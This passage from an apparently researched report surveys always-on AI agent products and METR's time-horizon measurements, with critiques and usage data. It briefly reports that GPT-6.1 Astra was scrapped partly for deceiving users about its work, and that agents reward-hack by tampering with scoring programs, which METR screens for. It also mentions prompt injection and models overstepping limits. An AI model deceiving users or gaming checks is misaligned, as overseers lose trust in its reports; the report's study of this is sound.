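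Developers who build their own products can also run Claude Managed Agents on a schedule, a feature in public beta. Each scheduled run starts a new session, according to Anthropic. The Japanese company Rakuten uses this feature to turn spreadsheet data into weekly or monthly reports, and Browserbase, which provides web browsers for agents, uses it to check that its public catalogue of browser skills still works. Like the nightly job described earlier, these agents remember nothing from previous runs unless the developer supplies a memory. This became easier when Anthropic added a memory feature to Managed Agents in public beta on April 23, 2026, according to *Claude Managed Agents*, a guide to the service.

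Ando is a company whose agents follow up with hiring and sales teams. Its founder says most users prefer to work with fewer agents, so they give one agent several jobs. An agent that monitors both hiring and sales has more opportunity to carry information from one to the other than two separate agents would.

OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal agent, went further than the scheduled products. It wakes every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* says these periodic turns run in the agent's main session, so the agent still has the existing conversation when it wakes. freeCodeCamp reports that the project collected 100,000 GitHub stars within its first week in late January 2026. It drew wide attention when the developer AJ Stuyvenberg described using the agent to buy a car. The agent handled the emails with dealers over several days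 and got $4,200 off the price.

That enthusiasm depended on a model provider's cooperation. On April 4, Anthropic cut off OpenClaw's use of OAuth tokens, which let a program act through a person's existing account. Campbell writes that this stranded workflows people relied on for their work. An agent that loses access to a model can suddenly stop working, even if it keeps its notes, timers and permissions.

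AWS's *Amazon Quick adds always-on agents, a sharper feed, and enterprise controls* (2026) announced on September 9 that agents in Quick, Amazon's assistant for office workers, would keep running in the cloud when the user's laptop is closed. Subscribers also got more "agent hours" each month, with the Professional plan going from 4 to 8 and the Enterprise plan from 8 to 18. If an agent hour means an hour of agent work, even the Enterprise allowance covers only 2.5% of a 720-hour month, which suggests Amazon expects its always-on agents to be idle most of the time.

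OpenAI tested something closer to Headlong. In August 2026, Wired found code for a "Persistent mode" in Codex, according to its report as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026). Existing modes stop after a few minutes or hours, even if the task isn't complete. In Persistent mode, Codex would "continue working until put to sleep". Its instructions tell the agent to keep working after it has answered the user's request and to create follow-up tasks for itself. It can pursue these across sessions, using past interactions and its knowledge of the user to decide what to do next. The instructions give the agent no additional permissions and require the user's approval before it changes anything outside the user's own system. OpenAI confirmed the test to Wired but said it had no immediate plans to release the mode, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI开始自己“找活干”？*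 (2026).

A month later, on September 29, OpenAI launched dots, a product with much of the same ambition. *Introducing dots* presents them as always-on agents "built to handle everything". Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) reports that when the user isn't working with a dot, it looks for ways to help by reading the connected apps with tools that can't change anything. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. Restricting the unprompted work to reading is a sensible use of permissions, because a bad idea can then waste only the user's attention.

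The journalist Casey Newton tested a dot for his newsletter Platformer. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer, answered a bookkeeper's questions, and helped fill in an insurance form by finding the lease and checking city websites and budget documents. A competent assistant could have done most of these tasks in minutes. The dot was useful because it had access to his email and files, and its ability to work over long periods mattered little.

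The table sets out the main products by what starts a run and what the next run can draw on.

| Product | Status | What wakes the agent | What it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code Routines | Launched in 2026 | A schedule, another program or an event on GitHub | The saved prompt and its access to services; normally a new session |
| Scheduled Claude Managed Agents | Public beta | A schedule | Stored credentials; a new session each time |
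| OpenClaw | Open source, popular since January 2026 | Messages and a regular heartbeat | Its main session |
| Amazon Quick | Cloud agents since September 2026 | A schedule or something it monitors | Results in the user's feed |
| Codex Persistent mode | In testing in August 2026 | Follow-up tasks it sets itself | Past interactions and knowledge of the user |
| OpenAI's dots | Launched September 2026, wider release in December | Messages and its own background research | What it has learned about the user's preferences |

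The products lower in the table run for longer, carry over more information from one task to the next, and have more influence over what they do next.

As of October 2026, ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026) lists nine such products, including Google's Gemini Spark, Meta's Muse and SpaceXAI's Grok Bot. However, Microsoft cancelled scheduled prompts for its Copilot agents, although another of its products, Copilot Autopilot, is on the list.

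The number of people using these products is much harder to establish than the number of products. OpenClaw's stars are bookmarks, and many people star projects they never install. Anthropic's announcement of scheduled agents names satisfied customers but gives no count of agents or runs. Amazon's agent hours are an allowance, and some subscribers may use none of them. The best sign of wide availability is OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, which on December 2 extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and announced that they are on by default for Enterprise customers. But a feature that is on by default can reach many accounts without anyone assigning it a task. These sources show that large companies are willing to sell always-on agents, but not that the agents do a large share of the work.

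### Why they came back

Anthropic calls the recent growth a *resurgence* and gives two main reasons. The latest models have better judgment, meaning they more reliably infer what the user wants and check in at the right times. They are also cheaper to run, especially on long tasks.

Judgment matters because a poor decision at night can go unnoticed for hours. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests the model, released on September 22, was much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse or to overstep its limits. It was also better than Opus 5 at resisting instructions hidden in the material it reads, which a mailbox agent needs. But newer models aren't always better. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had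 and hadn't done. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* notes that dots run on the older GPT-6 Astra.

The case about cost has firmer numbers behind it. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's guide, compared with 40% less on typical workloads. Part of the gap follows from the price list. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, sets out the prices per million tokens:

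| | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input | $5 | $4 | 20% |
| Output | $25 | $20 | 20% |
| Writing to the cache | $6.25 | $5 | 20% |
| Reading from the cache | $0.50 | $0.20 | 60% |

The biggest cut applies to cached text, and an agent rereads its whole transcript at every step. Suppose that each cycle adds the same amount of text, and that the harness writes it to the cache once and reads it back in every later cycle. Over *n* cycles, the average input cost per million tokens of transcript is then

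*w* + *r*(*n* − 1)/2,

where *w* is the price of writing to the cache and *r* the price of reading from it. For 10 cycles, this comes to $8.50 with Opus 5 and $5.90 with Opus 5.5, a saving of 31%. For 100 cycles the saving is 52%, and for 1,000 it is 59%. Output pulls the total back towards 20%, but the longer the run, the more the cheap rereading dominates. The programmer suwa_nobu, in *Claude Opus 5.5 の「40%安い」は、キャッシュの当たり方で24%にも59%にもなった*, likewise found that the advertised 40% could turn out to be anything from 24% to 59%, depending on how much of the text came from the cache.

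Lower prices can't account for the whole 78% drop, however. No price fell by more than 60%, so even a task that consisted entirely of cached reading would cost 40% of what it did before. To reach 22%, the model must also have used at least 45% fewer tokens per solved task, weighted by their old prices, by using fewer tokens per attempt or failing less often. This is an improvement in the model itself, and its size may differ on other tasks. The 78% figure comes from a single benchmark and compares two models sold by the same company.

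It also measures long tasks, whereas the mailbox agent's runs are short and hours apart. Providers keep text in the cache for only a limited time, so each run would be billed mostly at the prices that fell by 20%. Agents that work for long stretches without stopping gain most from cheap caching, whether they have one large task or, like Headlong, no particular task.

OpenAI's experience suggests that cost nonetheless constrained always-on agents. When dots were available only on the expensive Pro plan, chief executive Sam Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people use them. Two months later, OpenAI added dots to the Plus plan at no extra charge, which it attributed to efficiency gains.

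## Time horizons: how long a task agents can complete

Anthropic attributes the return of always-on agents partly to better models. METR publishes the best-known evidence of how fast models are improving, a chart that plots each model's release date against its *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent using the model completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

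GPT-4, from 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes. In November 2026, news reports put the best models' horizon at about a working week. For a 40-hour week, that is a 600-fold increase, or a little over nine doublings.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task is to write a particular function or train a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

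METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow success raises less than it would raise the ordinary average. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is five. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks in its January 2026 suite, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.

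METR then connects the model to a harness and runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on tokens and time. The runs are independent, so the agent carries nothing over from one to the next.

The last step is to fit a curve. Let *p* be the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours. METR assumes that

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*,

where the log on the left is the natural logarithm. The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. A more capable agent has a higher *α*, while *β* is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. METR estimates both numbers from the agent's results.

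At the 50% horizon the odds are even and the left side is zero, which gives

*t*₅₀ = 2^(*α*/*β*).

At the 80% horizon the left side is log 4, so

*t*₈₀ = 2^((*α* − log 4)/*β*).

These formulas don't use release dates. METR adds the dates only when it draws the chart, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that the exponential growth is therefore a finding rather than something built into the method.

### A worked example

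Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. The first is eight times the second, which is three doublings. Over those three doublings the odds fall from 4 to 1, so each doubling multiplies them by 4^(−1/3), or about 0.63. (In the formula, *β* = log 4 / 3 ≈ 0.46.)

A 48-hour task is two doublings longer than a 12-hour one. The odds of success are 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40, and the chance of success is 0.40 / 1.40, or about 28%. The same calculation gives the rest of the curve:

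| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 44 seconds | 99 | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 9 | 90% |
| 1.5 hours | 4 | 80% |
| 12 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 24 hours | 0.63 | 39% |
| 48 hours | 0.40 | 28% |
| 96 hours | 0.25 | 20% |

The curve is shallow, so this agent would finish one in five tasks that take a person 96 hours, but a user who wanted 99% reliability could trust it only with tasks that take a person under a minute. The top row is an extrapolation that METR would not publish. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones would ruin the result. If a bug makes one task in a hundred impossible, even a perfect agent could score only 99%. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have risen at similar rates.

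A shallow curve also makes the horizon sensitive to scoring. Agents sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, for instance by tampering with the program that checks their work. Researchers call this a reward hack. Suppose reviewers disallowed enough of the successes of the agent above to divide its odds of success by four at every task length, which would turn a success rate of 67% into 33%. Its 50% horizon would then fall from 12 hours to 1.5. METR looks for reward hacks with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before it settles the scores.

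### What the hours mean

The hours measure a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. The agent in the example might need only two or three hours for a task that takes a person 12 hours.

The 50% is also easy to misread, because it is an average over tasks, and an agent often succeeds or fails consistently on a given task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their analysis, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures,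 compared with the roughly 60% expected if every run had an independent chance of success given by the fitted curve. Rerunning an agent on a task it has failed is therefore unlikely to help much. Extra runs of the same task also add little statistical information, so the number of different tasks matters more.

METR also counts work as one long task only if it can't easily be split up. An example is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people (or a thousand copies of a model) could each take one and finish in an hour.

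By this standard, the agent that answers the furniture shop's email never does a long task. It could do the job for ten years with a time horizon of only a few minutes, because each email is a short task. It does have to get many of these short tasks right, and a 50% horizon is a poor guide to whether it can, because it measures the length of task an agent completes half the time. The shop needs far more than half its email handled correctly.

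The tasks also require little background. METR makes them self-contained so that they are fair to both people and agents, and suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster. METR notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code. Carried-over state is supposed to give an agent this background. METR tests agents without carried-over state, on tasks that don't require it, so a rising horizon is not evidence that agents are keeping more from one task to the next. An agent with good notes might also do much better on a familiar project than its horizon suggests.

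The curve also doesn't explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Longer tasks may give agents more chances to go wrong, or they may be harder from the start. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) tries to separate these explanations by reanalyzing METR's individual runs, but this requires assuming that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones.

### From minutes to a working week

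METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper by Thomas Kwa and colleagues. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They found little evidence of slower progress on somewhat more realistic tasks, but could not rule it out for the work that software engineers are paid to do. The length of the horizon varied by a large factor depending on the field and on whose times served as the human baseline.

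An exponential trend fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects a logistic trend, which would level off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It says the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

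The original suite had 170 tasks, of which only 14 took a person eight hours or more. In January, METR (2026) replaced it with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, including 31 of that length. This considerably narrowed the confidence intervals for recent models. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* counts 155 tasks that appear in both suites, so the new suite is not an independent test of the trend.

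Several sources discuss the time horizons of individual models. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, uses Claude Opus 4.5 as its example. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) discusses that model's successor. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information on the newest models.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Reported by |
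| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 4 minutes | Nguyen and Fithian |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes | AXRP |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | Faisal |

Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

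Cotra nonetheless did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The upper end of the interval is more than twelve times the lower end, a gap of 3.6 doublings. That equals over a year of progress at one doubling every four months, or more than two years at the older pace of one every seven months. The comparison between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 therefore can't support any precise claim about acceleration.

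The interval is so wide because the test had few tasks that were hard for Opus 4.6. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. When an agent completes most of these long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on a handful of failures, and one or two different outcomes can move it by many hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, it warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

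METR responded with a new suite that includes tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one. It published the results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*; the full title includes the phrase "are getting harder to measure". Time horizons continued to grow exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months, and GPT-6 Astra was among the models that could finish about a week's work.

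A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, compared with eightfold at four months and tenfold at 3.6 months. News reports of the November update gave the earlier doubling time as four months, which fits the models of recent years. Kwa and colleagues' figure of seven months covered the whole period since 2019, so most of the acceleration happened before the new suite appeared.

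The new suite has longer tasks, but Faisal notes that its human times are mostly estimates. This is hard to avoid, since timing four experts on a task of several weeks would take months of skilled labour, and some of them would probably fail. As a result, "a working week" depends more on somebody's judgement of how long the work would take, and less on measured time, than "four minutes" did.

### Which tasks happen to be in the suite

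Having few long tasks makes horizon estimates less reliable even when the human times are sound. In December 2025 the blogger shash42 argued in *How to game the METR plot* that the original results for tasks of a few hours depended heavily on cybersecurity contests, in which players break into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. There were only six tasks of two to four hours, most of them such contests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed them all. Companies were wary of teaching models to hack at the time, so the failures might reflect that caution more than the tasks' difficulty. A company could lengthen its model's measured horizon by training on such contests, especially as descriptions of the tasks are public.

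That criticism concerned the old suite, and shash42 offered the explanation for Sonnet's score only as a suspicion. METR largely accepts the general point. In a March analysis for METR (2026), Alexander Barry examined how much the results depend on the statistical methods and the tasks. Reasonable changes to the methods mostly left the horizons within METR's published intervals, though Barry notes that these are very wide. The choice of tasks mattered more. The suite has only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, so the results depend heavily on which topics happen to be common at a given length and how messy those tasks are.

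Barry replies that the intervals already allow for this, but they do so only for the kinds of task that METR has. If an important kind of work is missing, even careful statistical analysis of the other tasks can't show how agents would do on it. METR has studied other fields separately and found similar exponential trends at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an agent with a horizon of a week in software might have a horizon of only minutes in another field.

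### Errors in the human times

METR's fitted curve treats the human time for each task as exact. On 29 November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, dropped that assumption and recalculated the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less secure:

- Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
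- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR averages only the successes, so if one engineer finishes in four hours and three others give up, the task counts as four hours long.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time holds up for a simple reason. Suppose every human time is wrong by the same factor *c*. Every horizon *h* then becomes *c* × *h*, and on the logarithmic scale of the chart

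log₂(*ch*) = log₂ *c* + log₂ *h*.

All the points move up or down by the same amount, and the slope of the trend stays as it was.

Uncertainty of a factor of 2.3 in the level of the time horizon matters less for forecasts than for decisions about using agents now. It means a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, which is a real problem for a manager deciding whether to hand an agent a two-day job this week. But a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, it changes the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by a little over four months.

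Known errors in the human task times bias horizon estimates in both directions. Ignoring failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are, which understates horizons. Because the professionals it timed lack the background of someone already doing the job, METR says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, which overstates horizons.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't rule out. Suppose METR timed its one-hour tasks correctly, but its 32-hour tasks would take an ordinary professional 64 hours. An apparent rise from one hour to 32 would really be a rise to 64, which is six doublings instead of five. If that rise took 20 months, the true doubling time would be 3.3 months instead of four. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the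 data that would settle this.

### Unequal steps on the scale

Nguyen and Fithian question something else, the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They borrow their method from the design of exams, where statisticians estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the questions are METR's tasks and the students are the 26 models. In the simpler of their two versions, the formula becomes

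log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* *f*(log₂ *t*),

where *f* is a smooth curve, the same for all models, that can bend but never falls. If METR's assumption were right, *f* would be a straight line.

The curve relating a task's difficulty for AI to the time it takes a person is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is barely harder for an AI than one that takes three. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

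To check this, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted their curves to about four-fifths of the task families (groups of related tasks) and predicted the results on the others. Both of their versions were more accurate than the standard approach on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and the new estimates for some of these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the most capable models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

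When they ignored human time and plotted each model's estimated ability, *α*, on a suitably stretched scale, the points almost exactly matched METR's horizons (*R*² = 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match). METR's chart therefore seems to track the models' ability on these tasks very well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the straight line, which holds approximately for tasks of up to about 30 hours, may not continue for longer ones. If one-week and four-week tasks turned out to be about equally hard for an AI, as three-minute and 25-minute tasks are, the horizon could jump from one week to four with hardly any improvement in the models. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the horizon could stall while the models kept getting better. Nguyen and Fithian published this in October, a month before METR's longer tasks appeared. Their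 method could reveal such departures from the line, but where the human times are mostly estimates, a flat stretch might reflect either the tasks' difficulty or errors in the estimates.

The time a task takes a human can also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. It predicts success well overall on METR's software tasks, but when METR tried the same approach on questions about videos, the correlation was low and METR doubted whether the measure was sound there. A 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, cited by Nguyen and Fithian, also found that human time predicted little across a broad range of ordinary work tasks.

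### Tasks that need judgment

All these numbers come from work that a program can check. METR acknowledges that most real work involves other people and often has no clear test of success. In the original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. Code can also pass every test and still be unacceptable to any project team, and in later work agents' results dropped substantially when METR judged their whole output instead of relying on automatic scoring.

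For the November update, METR added tasks for which no such program exists. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

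Models did improve at designing evaluations, though. METR rated the best recent ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". This seems slightly inconsistent with the finding that no design was useful. Faisal's explanation is that a promising design isn't necessarily usable.

The way models are trained may explain the gap. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check each attempt immediately, but a choice of research direction may take years to prove right or wrong. In the same week, OpenAI reported that its models similarly did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original suite.

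The gap matters for always-on agents because many of their decisions have no automatic check. The mailbox agent has to decide whether a complaint is serious enough to interrupt the clerk, and whether an instruction about late orders also covers a damaged one. Either decision takes a person a few seconds, so it would count as a very short task when measured by human time, but an agent with a horizon of a week could still get it wrong.

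METR has too few judgment tasks so far to estimate a doubling time. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that AI will spread gradually, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

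## How long agents run and how much they finish in real use

On METR's tests, the best agents have a time horizon of about a working week. In everyday use, agents run for much shorter stretches and often fail at much shorter tasks. One possible reason is that people give agents less freedom than they could handle, as Anthropic concluded in February 2026. The tests also seem to overstate how well agents do real work, based on figures that OpenAI and Google published in the autumn.

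### How long Claude works between human messages

Anthropic's autonomy study used data from Claude Code and from the company's interface for outside developers. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but from the developer interface it sampled 998,481 separate tool calls and can't tell which ones belong together. The run times therefore come only from Claude Code, and only from interactive sessions. A turn ended when Claude finished or asked a question, or when the user interrupted it.

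The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. It stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was similarly steady. Anthropic's later study found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so they used it heavily but in short exchanges.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January. At four turns per session, a turn longer than the 99.9th percentile occurs once in every 250 sessions.

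Anthropic suggests that people came back from their holidays to more tightly defined work, and notes that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. New users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if existing users don't change their habits. Suppose that 10 turns in 10,000 last longer than 45 minutes, and new users then add 10,000 short turns. The ten long turns are now one in 2,000, so the 99.9th percentile falls.

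Experience also changes how people supervise. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can turn on automatic approval for everything. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. This is probably because people who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong, instead of catching problems when they approve each action. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks.

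Claude itself ended many turns early. On complex tasks it stopped to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. Some of the commonest reasons on each side had little to do with ability:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
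| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang" in these data, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Turn length rose smoothly rather than jumping with each new release, which suggests that turns grew longer not only because models improved but also because users were learning to trust the tool and trying more ambitious work. Within Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also compares METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasted only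 about 42 minutes.

As Anthropic acknowledges, that last comparison is between human working time and clock time, and this difference could explain the whole gap at the top end. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers 4.9 hours of human work, so the longest turns would already have been at METR's horizon. The median turn would cover only about five minutes of human work, but many requests are small. An overhang also requires that people have longer tasks they could usefully hand over but don't.

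The other evidence is suggestive at best. People take time to adopt a new model and find out what it can do, so even improvements that come entirely from the models could produce a smooth curve. We would also expect fewer interventions and more successes if users gave agents more freedom as soon as the agents' performance justified it.

Turn length is a poor proxy for autonomy. Anthropic's Fast Mode generates Opus 4.6's output 2.5 times faster, which would cut a 45-minute turn to 18 minutes if the whole turn were spent generating output. Subagents working in parallel also shorten turns, while slow tests and repeated mistakes lengthen them. An agent that asks a sensible question after two minutes has a shorter turn than one that guesses wrong and works for an hour.

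A highly autonomous agent may run only briefly at a time. Anthropic had Claude rate the tool calls from outside developers for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Routine system checks during heartbeats averaged 8.0, among the highest scores, and watching email for urgent business messages averaged 7.5. Both scored below 2 for risk. These are typical jobs for an always-on agent, but a single check may take only seconds. Because Anthropic can't link the calls into sessions, it can't tell how long such agents stay in service or what they carry over from one run to the next.

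### More agents at once

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, covers total running time instead of the length of a turn. It compares the hours coding agents run in OpenAI's research organisation with the hours people work there. The agents' total was lower until June, but by mid-August they ran for almost 25 hours, or 3.1 eight-hour workdays, for every human workday.

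The total is weak evidence of how long any one agent works alone, because one agent running day and night or three running through office hours would nearly reach it. OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once, so parallel work explains at least part of the increase.

Parallel use is less common outside the research organisation, but Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who made at least one request that the researchers estimate would take an experienced person more than eight hours also rose nearly tenfold from the start of 2026. One such request is enough to count a user, whether or not the agent completed it.

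### How much the agents finish at OpenAI

OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably inflates the success rates, since agents tend to do best on work that is easy to check.

OpenAI updated its method and published new results on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

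| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, then, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had done in March on tasks half as long.

Many other tasks succeeded with help. In its September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If exactly half of successes need help, an unaided success rate of 13% means an overall rate of 26%. OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents useful even when they need help. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep their coding agents. An agent that needs one correction during the workday is still a great help, but if it needs that correction overnight, the work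 stops until somebody wakes up.

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the other 75% as failures, but agents may have completed some of those tasks with a person's help.

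Monitoring suits scheduled agents well, and 79% is high compared with the rest. But an agent with a 79% chance of getting through each night unaided would get through a whole week only about 19% of the time, if the nights were independent (0.79⁷ ≈ 0.19).

### When people change what they delegate

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise since March isn't a reliable measure of improvement in the agents. For example, if agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving tasks, an equal mix of the two would give an overall rate of 52%. Increasing monitoring to 70% of the tasks would raise the overall rate to 63% without any improvement in the agents.

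Something like this may have happened, since OpenAI's September report says that monitoring was among the uses that grew most between January and August. But the report also says that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often, and harder assignments within each time band would hide some of the agents' improvement. Without success rates for each kind of work at both dates, we can't tell which effect was larger.

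For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which gives an existing model further training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, delegation habits can't explain this difference. However, the pilot used only one task, and because it measured people and agents working together, it doesn't show how much longer Fable 5 could have worked unattended.

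### Paid freelance projects

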